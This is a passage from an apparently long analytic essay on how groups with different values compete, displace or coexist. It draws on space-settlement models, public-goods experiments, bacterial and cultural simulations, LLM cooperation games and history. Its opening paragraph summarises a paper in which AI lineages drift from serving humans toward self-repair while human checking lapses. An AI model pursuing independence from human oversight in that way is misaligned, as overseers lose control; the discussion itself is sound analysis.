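Dependence can also weaken gradually. An AI lineage can invest in its ability to repair itself, and once this gives more protection for the same resources than serving humans does, selection switches completely from service to self-repair. Where human help is limited, each AI gets less of it as the AI population grows, so help becomes less worth earning. Humans may also stop rewarding the right behaviour, because checking takes effort from those who do it but benefits everyone. The paper describes its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Most of its results assume that AI behaviour adapts at once, although in one set of its simulations the adjustment took between 12 and 45 human generations.

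Several of these assumptions could hold for augmented people. Augmenters who relied on the same implants, data centres or power grid could all be hit by the same failure, and abstainers who had kept older skills might be able to help them. The abstainers could favour neighbours who had treated them well. Harm that increases with the stronger group's relative size also resembles competition for land between the two communities.

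The proof's most important assumption, that a failure without outside help leaves no survivors, fits augmented people badly. People with brain implants would lose some abilities if the implants failed, but most would still be able to eat, work and have children. Uploads come closer to meeting the assumption, since they cannot run without hardware, but they could keep their own repair crews. The proof also assumes that one repair can serve everyone, as a software patch does, but ten thousand abstainers could not feed or nurse half a million augmenters.

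The model differs from human groups in two further ways. Nobody in the model switches groups, whereas abstainers' children can become augmenters, so the abstainers could disappear through conversion even if the augmenters depended on them completely. The AI units also do not plan. Augmenters who saw that they relied on a neighbour could decide to build a substitute within a few years, long before selection had any effect, or to keep the relationship because they valued it.

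People can also bargain over the help they give, but the model leaves this out. In the example of the ten periods, suppose that the abstainers do work the augmenters cannot do for themselves, and will stop if they are cheated. The augmenters hand over the first period's yield and promise 44 in each later period. This is worth 496 in total to the abstainers, which is enough to prevent an attack. If the augmenters would lose 30 a period without the work, keeping the promise leaves them 504 over the last nine periods and breaking it leaves them 460, so they have a reason to keep it even without a treaty. If machines take over part of the work, and the augmenters would lose only 20 a period without the rest, breaking the promise leaves them 550. The abstainers can foresee this, so they are again better off attacking in the first period.

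## Models of settlement beyond Earth

In the population models, the group that multiplies fastest gains share while there is empty land. Once the land is full, a slow-growing group can survive if its neighbours want little of what it lives on. Settlement beyond Earth would open up a great deal of empty land. That could help the abstainers, because augmenters who wanted more room could find it elsewhere and leave the valley alone. It could also give almost everything to whichever group cared most about expanding. Assadi lists this as one way an evolutionary future might come about.

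New territory would relieve crowding only for a time. Settlers cannot travel faster than light, so the volume within their reach grows at most with the cube of time. It would grow eightfold between years 1,000 and 2,000 of expansion, while a population growing by 1 per cent a year would grow about 21,000-fold in the same period. Older settlements would fill up, and free land would remain only at the outer edge.

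### Hanson's race at the frontier

Hanson's 1998 model describes behaviour at the edge of settlement. A "seed" flies to an "oasis", such as a star with usable matter and energy, and builds a colony there, which later launches its own seeds. The colonists choose which oases to aim for, how long to wait before launching, and how fast, how far and how well protected their seeds should fly. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because Hanson sees no way to enforce a claim on an empty star against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He assumes that colonies are independent and vary in their values, and that technology has stopped improving.

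If a colony stays for s years and its seeds then fly a distance x at speed v, and the time needed to stop is ignored, the group advances at

average speed = x / (s + x/v)

Suppose two groups set out side by side, and both travel between stars in 20-year flights, covering 10 light-years at half the speed of light. Each of the first group's colonies launches the next flight after 100 years, so the group advances at 8.3 per cent of the speed of light. The second group's colonies each spend ten more years on music and gardens before launching, so it advances at 7.7 per cent. After about 1,600 years the first group is one flight ahead, and the second finds every new star it reaches already settled.

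Selection also removes any surplus of surviving seeds. If colonies at the leading edge regularly landed more than one surviving seed each, some could give up the extras to launch sooner or fly further, and would pull ahead. The edge is stable only when, on average, one seed from each colony survives. Better protection for seeds then becomes extremely valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, doubling its resistance to damage lets one in a million survive, and doubling it again lets one in a thousand survive. Colonists would therefore put a great deal of their resources into tougher seeds and very little into comfort.

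The frontier colonists in the model are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the advancing wave, but they discount anything that falls behind it. Competition therefore rewards patience, as Christiano expected, but only when it helps colonists expand.

In Hanson's model, many colonists fall behind the leading edge through bad luck. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry to catch up and do not build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. Resources that support rapid growth would be gone, and abandoned mines and launchers might remain, but most starlight and much of the matter would be untouched. A slower group could live on these leftovers. Hanson says his model's most serious omission may be slower waves of colonists with different preferences. But a second wave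 from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would have reached only about half the first wave's volume at any given time.

In March 1998 a correspondent suggested to Hanson that squatters would soon follow the pioneers, which he found plausible but had not modelled. His *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes a related possibility, in which a group can stay competitive at the frontier for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few people behind at an oasis. Those people develop the place and can then repel invaders indefinitely. Long after the wave of colonization has passed, the mix of groups in a region depends on which pioneers left settlers there. Selection works only weakly against leaving settlers, so the settlers' values could be almost anything.

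This later version leaves much more room for diversity than the wildfire model. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. He also thought frontier colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives, and that an intense race might favour close cooperation among colonists on the same path.

### A handicap of one part in a trillion

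Carl Shulman's two civilisations, mentioned at the start, come from a 2012 post replying to the 1998 model. He called the one that wants to create good lives the Eudaimonians and the other the Locusts. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed first and create good lives later. Shulman was applying the patience argument to space, and he estimated how much would be lost by the delay.

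A self-copying probe needs engines, fuel, a factory and an AI with star maps and technical manuals, which might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Instructions to create good lives later, or to obey orders that arrive from behind the frontier, might add one part in a billion to the stored data. Because the data make up only a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman supposed that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind.

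At nearly the speed of light, that is a delay of less than four days. If the first group to land keeps the star, the Eudaimonians could lose it because of this delay, but only if every flight ran exactly to plan. Shulman pointed out that the spacing of stars, collisions on the way and other chance factors would change arrival times by far more. If chance shifted each arrival by about a year either way, the Eudaimonians would still arrive first 49.7 per cent of the time.

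In an endless universe, any handicap would keep adding up and eventually decide the race. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would gain that distance after travelling 10 trillion light-years. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede too fast to reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit for travel at the speed of light at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. At that distance, the Eudaimonians would be only 0.015 light-years behind.

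The conclusion depends on the instructions weighing very little. A handicap of one part in a million would leave the Eudaimonians 15,000 light-years behind at the limit, far more than random delays could hide. A group that wanted to send living bodies, farmland or a whole community would have a much larger handicap.

Shulman also expected the probes' aims to last, because digital copies can be checked against one another and error-correcting codes make a lasting change far less likely than in living things. This would remove the variation that selection works on, as in Yudkowsky's example of the encrypted nanodevices. In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that a group with a large share of the first frontier could control a large share of the resources left unburned, but only if it competed as aggressively as its rivals and used an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis was too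 far behind to affect the race. He added that this requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

His answer leaves the designers with the difficulty of stating their aims correctly, once, for machines that would act on them billions of years later. Error correction prevents accidental changes, but a probe that learns or redesigns itself might change its aims in other ways. A commenter on the post worried that probes with changed aims could outcompete the rest. The commenter also objected that if settled systems were hard to defend, their owners would have to spend everything on arms and would never get to create good lives. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large, and that a threatened group could at least use its resources quickly.

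Sandberg's calculations give a further reason to doubt that expansion must use up all resources. Selection needs many generations, and Hanson's colonists go through many because their flights are short. Crossing 100,000 light-years in flights of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations. In an earlier design by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, a single solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy, so there are very few generations.

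Spending more on speed also soon brings little benefit. If a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them, their speed v, compared with the speed of light c, is

v/c = √(1 − f²)

Using half the resources as energy allows expansion at 87 per cent of the speed of light, and using nine tenths allows 99.5 per cent. Beyond that, interstellar dust and radiation limit the speed. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion would take very little compared with the resources it could reach, except in a contest where both sides have reached the speed limit and gamble by launching vast numbers of extra probes.

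### When one group starts richer

Shulman's civilisations start as equals, but Sandberg also considers two groups from the same species with unequal resources. He finds that the richer group takes everything if each can see what the other is doing, because it can use its extra resources to send faster probes to the same targets. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer group could match it there too, so only secrecy, surprise or luck would help the poorer group.

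A group with fewer resources can win through better strategy if the richer group makes a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years to make the direct trip, but arrives after 214 years if it gathers resources from nearby stars before launching for the destination. The richer group could have won by doing the same.

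A small handicap in speed would therefore matter much less to the abstainers than the 0.7 per cent of joint income they had left in the earlier example. They would win no star that the augmenters wanted, whatever either group valued. By Shulman's argument, groups are protected if they are patient and roughly equal in strength when the race begins.

### Would distant settlers fight?

Phil Torres warned in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), and in a longer academic paper, that settled worlds might destroy one another. He argued that people who spread from Earth to Mars and then to planets around other stars would evolve into different species in their different environments and develop their own political and religious traditions. With no common authority, they would live in what the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a war of all against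 all. Hobbes's remedy was the Leviathan, a state with a monopoly on force, but in Nautilus Torres thought a Leviathan for all settled worlds unpromising. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes his paper's conclusion that "every second of delayed colonization" would be immensely desirable. The argument drew on *Dark Skies*, a 2020 book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney that also warns against settling space.

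The astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018) replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin come from biological evolution, and that beings who copy themselves digitally would probably lose these traits. But he also writes that a being devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and would spread its own values through the universe. This is selection among values, much as Hanson describes it. If competition at the frontier rewards taking territory, settlers may come to want territory even if they did not inherit that desire through biological evolution.

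Cirkovic's points about distance are more persuasive. Signals cross the Solar System in minutes or hours, so a common government could work there, and a colony on Mars need not be more dangerous than a rival country on Earth. Between nearby stars the delays are years or decades, which he compares to those in ancient empires. He would expect some of the consequences that Torres attributes to all settlement, but only across a galaxy, where delays reach millennia, or between galaxies.

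Long distances also make conquest difficult. Suppose a group wants to seize a settled star 10 light-years away and can travel at half the speed of light. It sees the star as it was 10 years ago, and its fleet needs 20 years to get there. If the defenders' economy grows by 3 per cent a year, they will be 2.4 times as strong when the fleet arrives as they looked when it was launched. They also have 10 years' warning, because the light from the launch reaches them before the fleet does. Hanson assumes that an invasion would cost far more than the captured resources were worth. Sandberg adds that defenders able to turn matter into energy could waste their own resources and leave the invader with a net loss, though neither proves that conquest would be unprofitable.

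Destroying a settlement may be much easier than capturing it. If a projectile crosses the same 10 light-years at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 37 days, and each kilogram strikes with the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT. Hanson accepts that weapons able to destroy an oasis from far away might be cheap. Torres makes a more extreme claim, that future weapons could destroy entire galaxies. Cirkovic calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and the energy from completely converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns, but a frightened group would need to destroy only a neighbour's inhabited worlds.

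Torres's argument is therefore stronger for wars started out of fear than for wars started for gain. A group that expected a neighbour to become dangerous might strike first, as the declining side does in Fearon's model. The danger would be greatest while each group lived around only one or two stars close to its rivals. A group spread over many stars could survive a first strike and retaliate, unless the attacker could hide the strike's origin. A fleet sent 1,000 light-years at half the speed of light would arrive 3,000 years after the events that prompted its launch. The distances that make a common government impossible also make rivals slower to threaten one another.

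Cirkovic also objects that Torres's reasoning would justify repressive control on Earth. If groups with different values are dangerous enough to justify forbidding settlement, that danger could also justify preventing such groups from forming on Earth, and the abstainers would be among the first to suffer from that policy.

### The first division of the stars

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that star systems may be so easy to defend that conquering them would never be worthwhile. As in other cases where defence has the advantage, the final distribution would then depend heavily on the first one, even if owners later sold or gave away some systems. He considers three ways to make the first distribution. Under "finders keepers", the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins would keep their power. An auction would favour the richest groups. A deliberate allocation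 might follow moral principles, but those principles could be mistaken.

Sandberg counts about 10 billion target stars in the galaxy. Suppose the abstainers have 1.7 per cent of the people and 0.7 per cent of the income when the stars are divided. Suppose also that they launch no probes, and that in an auction each community would spend the same fraction of its income and pay the same price per star.

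| Rule | Abstainers' share | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | 0 per cent | 0 |
| Auction | 0.7 per cent | 70 million |
| Equal share for each person | 1.7 per cent | 170 million |
| Equal share for each community | 50 per cent | 5 billion |

The abstainers want to farm their valley and have no use for these stars, but the augmenters want the stars. The abstainers could therefore trade their claims for a guarantee that they will keep the valley. Even the smallest share would give them something to bargain with, whereas under "first to arrive" they would have nothing to offer. They would also need a way to enforce the guarantee after giving up their claims.

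As with land on Earth, the date of the division matters as much as the rule. In an auction 250 years earlier, the abstainers could have bought half the stars. MacAskill thinks settlement might become possible surprisingly soon after AI starts speeding up its own development. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy within reach.

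Any rule also needs enforcement. In a message to Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson wrote that property rights, if they had any effect, would slow colonisation. Colonists who broke the rules could then get ahead of the rest, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long.

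His 2008 chapter argues that enforcement could work only for a limited period. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced expeditions can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, later expeditions can no longer catch up. His 1998 model implies that colonists should not leave in earnest until growth at home begins to slow. The best time to leave is therefore about when the home region loses its power over those who leave.

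Sandberg likewise warns that coordination becomes impossible over large distances, so ground rules must be set before settlers lose contact. Kovic (2021) reports that space governance has made almost no progress in recent decades and doubts that effective rules will come in time. Torres favours delaying settlement to gain time, and *The Case Against The Stars*, a book by C. Peppiatt, concludes that nobody should begin irreversible colonisation now.

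A delay in launching would be hard to maintain. Sandberg shows that even a rational group in a race may prefer to wait, because over a billion light-years a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. But waiting favours the richer group, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret.

The groups could instead program the agreed division of stars into the probes and inspect every probe before launch. A list of which stars belong to whom would take up little memory, so it need not slow the journey much more than Shulman's instructions would. The inspectors would still have to confirm that each probe would obey the list, which is the same unsolved problem as in MacAskill's treaties enforced by AGI.

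## Experiments and simulations of competing groups

The models of growth, war and settlement all rest on assumptions about how people behave. Experiments with people and bacteria, and simulations of hundreds or thousands of simple individuals, show in more detail how one group replaces another and what prevents this.

### Choosing between two communities

The nearest test with people is an experiment that the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes it in detail. Eighty-four people, in seven groups of 12, played 30 rounds anonymously. At the start of each round, everyone chose between two communities. Each member then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their community's pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally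 among that community's members, including those who had put in nothing.

Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one community, members could spend these to punish or reward each other after seeing who had contributed what. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave the target one. In the other community, members could only keep their tokens.

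Each member earns 52 tokens in a round if all members contribute everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. But in a community of eight, a member who contributes one token gets back only a fifth of it, so she earns more by keeping her tokens and sharing in what the others contribute. People who do this are called free riders.

In the first round, only 36.9 per cent of participants chose the community with punishment. They earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the other community. Free riders had the strongest reason to avoid punishment, since they earned 49.7 tokens without it and 30.2 with it. But almost half of those who chose the punishing community contributed at least 15 tokens, and nearly three quarters of these high contributors also paid to punish people who gave little. The high contributors who punished made up about 13 per cent of all participants.

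In the community without punishment, contributions fell, and free riders soon had no contributors left to benefit from. From the fifth round onwards, high contributors in the community with punishment earned more than free riders in the other. People moved, and by the last round 92.9 per cent had chosen the community with punishment, where they contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens. The few who remained in the other community contributed nothing.

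Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The table gives the share of people who chose punishment and the average earnings in the last round.

| Laboratory | Chose punishment, first round | Chose punishment, last round | Earnings with punishment | Earnings without |
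|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |

The main result held in five of the seven laboratories by criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance, and in Oxford more than a third of participants still chose a group without punishment at the end. In every new laboratory, at least half of the participants chose a group with punishment from the start, so the earlier reluctance to join one did not reappear.

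The community without punishment was displaced by conversion. It lost nearly all its members, although every participant stayed in the game to the end and neither community could attack the other. People lost money to fines only in a community they had chosen and could leave in the next round.

Migrants also adopted the habits of the community they joined. When people switched to the punishing community, 80 per cent of them raised their contribution, and 27 per cent went from giving nothing to giving everything from one round to the next. About 63 per cent began punishing others immediately. They could have earned more by contributing and leaving the punishment to others, so Gürerk and his co-authors attribute the punishing to conformity. Conforming came to cost little, because more people shared the cost of punishing and fewer needed to be punished. In the last ten rounds, the earnings of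 high contributors who punished were less than 2 per cent below those of high contributors who did not.

Rewards had no such effect. In a later version of the experiment, Gürerk offered as the alternative a community that could only reward its members, and cooperation there fell to low levels. A community that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, a 2013 experiment on a shared resource, similarly found that rewards alone increased cooperation only a little, while even fines too small to make selfishness unprofitable increased it considerably.

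These results depend on the ability to leave. Participants could change community in every round at no cost, and they always saw the average earnings in both. If they had been unable to move, most of the original 84 would have stayed in the community without punishment and earned less. The abstainers' children would have to give up their family, work and faith to join the augmenters, and they could only guess how their lives would turn out. The augmenters might also refuse to admit them.

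It is unknown whether the result depends on group size. Lo Iacono and colleagues used groups of 12, and list larger populations, costlier punishment and non-European cultures among the conditions still to be tested. In a community of 10,000, more people could share the work of punishing, but nobody could see what everyone contributed.

The two communities differed in their rules but not clearly in their values. Someone who gives nothing in one round and everything in the next has probably kept the same aims and responded to a new incentive. The experiment therefore shows how fast people may abandon an arrangement that serves them badly. It is weaker evidence about people who would rather be poor than give up their way of life.

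### Three strains that beat one another in a circle

Researchers can watch bacteria compete over many generations. In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested three strains of Escherichia coli, a common gut bacterium, that compete as in rock, paper, scissors. The first strain makes a poison that kills the second. The second outgrows the third, which resists the poison but grows more slowly as a result. The third outgrows the first, because making the poison slows growth even more than resisting it does.

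The biologists grew all three strains together in different conditions for a week, or about 66 generations. On the surface of a still plate, where each cell competed only with its neighbours, all three persisted. Patches of one strain advanced into patches of another and lost ground elsewhere to the third. In a shaken flask, the poison reached every sensitive cell, and the sensitive strain disappeared. The resistant strain then outgrew the poisoner and won, although the poisoner was more aggressive and the sensitive strain had grown faster.

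In a third set of conditions, the biologists grew the bacteria on plates but scrambled the pattern each time they moved the community to a fresh plate. The result was almost the same as in the flask, which showed that mixing, rather than the change from a solid surface to a liquid, caused the different outcome. In their computer simulation, too, all three strains coexisted only if competition was local. Even then, coexistence could break down if making or resisting the poison burdened the bacteria too much or too little.

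Movement by the individuals themselves has a similar effect. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, simulated three such species whose members could move. All three survived and formed moving spirals when mobility was below a certain level, but only one survived when it was above that level.

Human groups could also form a circle of this kind. Suppose a military order could rob the augmenters, the augmenters attracted the abstainers' children, and the abstainers outgrew the military order by having more children. All three might then survive if distance kept competition local, but fast travel might leave only one. The experiment gives no reason to expect augmenters and abstainers to coexist if they are the only groups. Two groups cannot form a circle, and if one beats the other everywhere, local competition only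 slows the displacement.

### Lasting coexistence in a single flask

Coexistence can also arise without separation in space. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory and its successors have kept 12 populations of E. coli growing in flasks of sugar solution. Every day they move 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows for about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Lenski designed the conditions to be simple, with well-mixed flasks, no predators and only a little glucose, so biologists expected the best competitor to take over each time.

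Good, McDonald and colleagues sequenced the DNA of frozen samples taken every 500 generations and found that long-lasting coexistence had arisen spontaneously in most of the populations (*The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, 2017). In nine of the 12, two lineages lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations while both continued to evolve (*Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*). Researchers had first noticed this coexistence by accident, because one type formed large colonies and the other small ones (*Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*).

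The two types use different foods at different times of day. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023) explain the mechanism in the best-studied population in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*. One type grows about 20 per cent faster on fresh glucose but gives off acetate as waste. When the glucose runs out, the slower type switches sooner to eating this acetate. The more common the fast type is, the more acetate there is for its rival, so each type gains when it is rare, which meets the condition for coexistence in the population equations. The mixture settled into a stable balance whether the researchers started with fast and slow types at ten to one, one to one or one to ten.

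Coexistence depended on the food supply. When the researchers added plenty of acetate, the slow type no longer needed the fast type's waste, and the fast type died out. The fast type also died out when the researchers replaced glucose with glycerol, on which neither type gives off acetate. In their simulations, two strains often coexisted, but adding a third always eliminated one of the three.

One of the two may also improve until the other can no longer keep up. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, traced two lineages in another of the 12 populations that coexisted for more than 6,000 generations. One had a slight advantage when rare, which protected it until the other accumulated enough useful mutations to drive it extinct. This took about two and a half years in the laboratory,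 but 6,000 human generations would last about 150,000 years. Augmenters, however, would look for improvements on purpose, whereas mutations bring them slowly and at random.

A way of life can also survive without the group that practises it. When researchers isolated one of two coexisting types, it repeatedly split into two again. The new type shared some growth traits with the one it replaced, but it descended from that type's rival. Similarly, if the abstainers disappeared, some of the augmenters' descendants might take up farming in the valley, but the abstainers' religion and customs could still be gone.

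### How neighbours become alike or stay different

In *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a simulation to study why differences persist if people become more alike when they interact. He modelled a ten-by-ten grid of villages. Each village has a culture made up of several features, such as language or dress, and each feature has one of several possible traits. The program repeatedly picks a village and one of its neighbours. The chance that they interact equals the share of features for which they have the same trait. If they interact, the first village copies the neighbour's trait for one feature on which they differ.

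Two neighbours that agree on two of five features have a 40 per cent chance of interacting, and if they do, they then agree on three. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact. The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

With five features and ten possible traits for each, the map ended with an average of 3.2 separate cultures. With 15 possible traits, the average rose to 20, because more villages had nothing in common with their neighbours at the start. When Axelrod kept 15 traits but raised the number of features to ten, the average fell to 1.4. Neighbouring villages with more features are more likely to share at least one trait, which is enough for them to start copying others.

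Fewer cultures survived when each village could interact with 12 others instead of four. The number of surviving cultures rose as the map grew to about 12 by 12 villages, then fell on larger maps, where the process lasted longer and traits had more time to spread.

In this model, the abstainers would be safest if they had nothing in common with the augmenters, because even a shared language or market could lead to complete assimilation. Some strict religious communities do limit contact with outsiders, but other groups have traded for centuries without adopting each other's religion, which Axelrod's rule does not allow. Konstantin Klemm and colleagues found in 2003 that rare random changes in villages' traits eventually erase the surviving differences too, because they create new points of agreement across borders until one culture covers the map. The model leaves out births, fighting and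 wealth, so it isolates conversion from the other routes to displacement.

### Favouring one's own group

Ross Hammond and Axelrod's *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006) adds births and deaths. Each individual has one of four colours, which others can see but which have no other effect. It also has two rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for neighbours of other colours. This gives four strategies: help everyone, help nobody, help only one's own colour, or help only other colours. In each period, an individual has a 12 per cent chance of having a child if there is an empty place next to it. Helping a neighbour lowers this chance by one percentage point, and being helped raises it by three. Children inherit their parent's colour and rules, with rare mutations, and 10 per cent of individuals die in each period.

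After 2,000 periods, about three quarters of the population helped only their own colour, compared with the one quarter expected if selection had no effect.

Unconditional helpers lose ground at a border because they help neighbours who do not help them back. Suppose two neighbours of different colours each exchange help with three other neighbours, which raises their chance of having a child from 12 to 18 per cent. If one of the two helps everyone and the other helps only its own colour, the first one's chance falls to 17 per cent and the second's rises to 21 per cent.

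An individual that helped nobody would do even better in the middle of a generous group. But its children live next to it and inherit its selfishness, so a selfish family soon has mostly selfish neighbours and receives little help. This check on selfishness works only if children stay near their parents. If children could settle anywhere, selfish ones would always find new neighbours to exploit, and colour would be a poor guide to who returns help.

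In this simulation, a community that helps outsiders unconditionally can lose its share of the population even if nobody attacks it. The individuals cannot trade, make agreements or remember who helped them, which are the things that usually make such generosity worthwhile among people. Their colours also do not correspond to any difference in values. The result supports Millidge's point that competition can produce cooperation, but also the objection that this cooperation may not extend to outsiders.

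### War and the spread of large states

*War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), by Peter Turchin and colleagues, describes the simulation that comes closest to history. They wanted to explain how large states arose in Europe, Asia and Africa between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Large states need norms and institutions that let millions of strangers cooperate, such as honest officials or a religion that crosses tribal lines. These norms and institutions burden a community, so communities in the simulation lose them more easily than they gain them. Only war favours them, because states that have them win more often.

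The researchers divided the map into squares of about 100 kilometres a side. Each farming square begins as a small independent state. States attack their neighbours, and larger states with more cooperative norms are more likely to win. The winner annexes the loser's square, whose people may adopt the winner's norms. States can also break up, especially large ones with weak norms. Military technology based on horses, first chariots and later cavalry, starts near the Eurasian steppe and spreads outwards. The defeated are more likely to lose their own norms when the attackers have better technology.

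Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation's results with maps of every state larger than 100,000 square kilometres, drawn at 100-year intervals. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when such states were common. When they left out the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16 per cent.

This is a good match for so few rules, but it concerns where large states arose, not which peoples or values survived. A large state appearing in northern China at the right time would count as a success, whatever its people believed. The researchers also set the steppe as the starting point, so anything else that spread from there at a similar speed might fit the maps equally well. How fast war selects among norms depends on how often whole groups actually disappear, and the best-known estimates of that come from New Guinea.

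Mixing has a different role in this simulation than it does among the bacteria. Rough terrain and distance from the steppe protected small societies for centuries, but only until the new weapons arrived. The most relevant rule here links technology to conversion, since a large military advantage lets the winner change how the defeated live, not just who rules them. Augmentation could create such an advantage without horses or border wars, but the simulation cannot show whether those who held it would use it to change how others live.

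### Games between language models

Researchers now also run such games with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, instead of people. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), adapted the choice between a community with punishment and one without. Some models established cooperation and sustained it. Others alternated between cooperating and not cooperating, cooperated less over time, or followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had particular difficulty cooperating, while some models without this ability cooperated consistently. Nearly all the people in the original experiment ended up in the same community, but the outcome among language models depended on which model played.

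Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added inheritance in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, which appeared at the end of 2024. In their game, an agent can give some of its money to another, which receives twice the amount. Twelve agents play, the richest half survive, and new agents see the survivors' strategies before forming their own. After ten generations, agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned the most, followed by those on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and then OpenAI's GPT-4o. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude agents benefited. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so early chance events mattered.

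Each of these societies used a single model, so the results show which societies prosper on their own but not which would displace the others if they met. All the models in the second study date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Neither study is evidence about how people would behave. Language models learn from human writing, which includes accounts of these experiments, so an agent that punishes free riders may be repeating what it has read. The agents do not need food or land, give up nothing important when they leave a community, and have no children to keep in it. Their "generations" pass on a few lines of advice in minutes. The games may be more informative about AI agents that would bargain with the abstainers on the augmenters' behalf, because those agents' readiness to cooperate could depend on which company's model the augmenters had bought.

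## The historical record of displacement and coexistence

Human groups have displaced one another many times outside experiments, with land and lives at stake. In most of the cases in the table where the cause is clear, the winners had better means of getting food or fighting. The Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, are the only case where a difference in values clearly shaped the outcome.

| Groups | Time taken | Main route | What made the difference |
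|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe | Several thousand years | Disputed | Disputed |
| Foragers and farmers in Europe | About 2,500 years to cross the continent | Slower growth, then absorption | More food from the same land |
| Warring groups in New Guinea | Often less than a generation for one group | Dispossession | Strength in war |
| Moriori and Māori on the Chatham Islands | Less than 30 years | Killing, enslavement and loss of land | A law against killing, and guns |
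| Foragers and farmers in Central Africa | Not complete after thousands of years | None until recently | Different uses of the forest, and trade |

### Neanderthals: one outcome, several causes

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for roughly 400,000 years. Modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, and about 7,000 years later the Neanderthals had disappeared. Nobody knows what either species valued, but researchers have modelled this displacement in unusual detail, and models that assume very different causes produce the same outcome.

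*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) starts from the equations for competition over limited resources and lets each group's carrying capacity depend on its culture, such as the quality of its tools. In the model, larger populations produce more inventions, and better tools feed more people. A group on its own can therefore settle into either of two states, large with a high level of culture or small with a low one. Which state it reaches may depend on its history, even if Neanderthals and modern humans were equally intelligent.

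Suppose a region can feed 40 bands with simple tools or 100 with better ones, and both competition coefficients are 0.6. If Neanderthals and modern humans both have simple tools, each species ends up with 25 bands. If only the modern humans have better tools, their 100 bands compete with the Neanderthals as strongly as 60 Neanderthal bands would. The region can still feed only 40 Neanderthal bands, so the Neanderthals die out.

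The newcomers can win even if they start with fewer people. Gilpin and colleagues found this more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, presumably because a small group then multiplies before it loses skills that only a large group can maintain. Feldman assumed that the tools also served as weapons, according to Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016).

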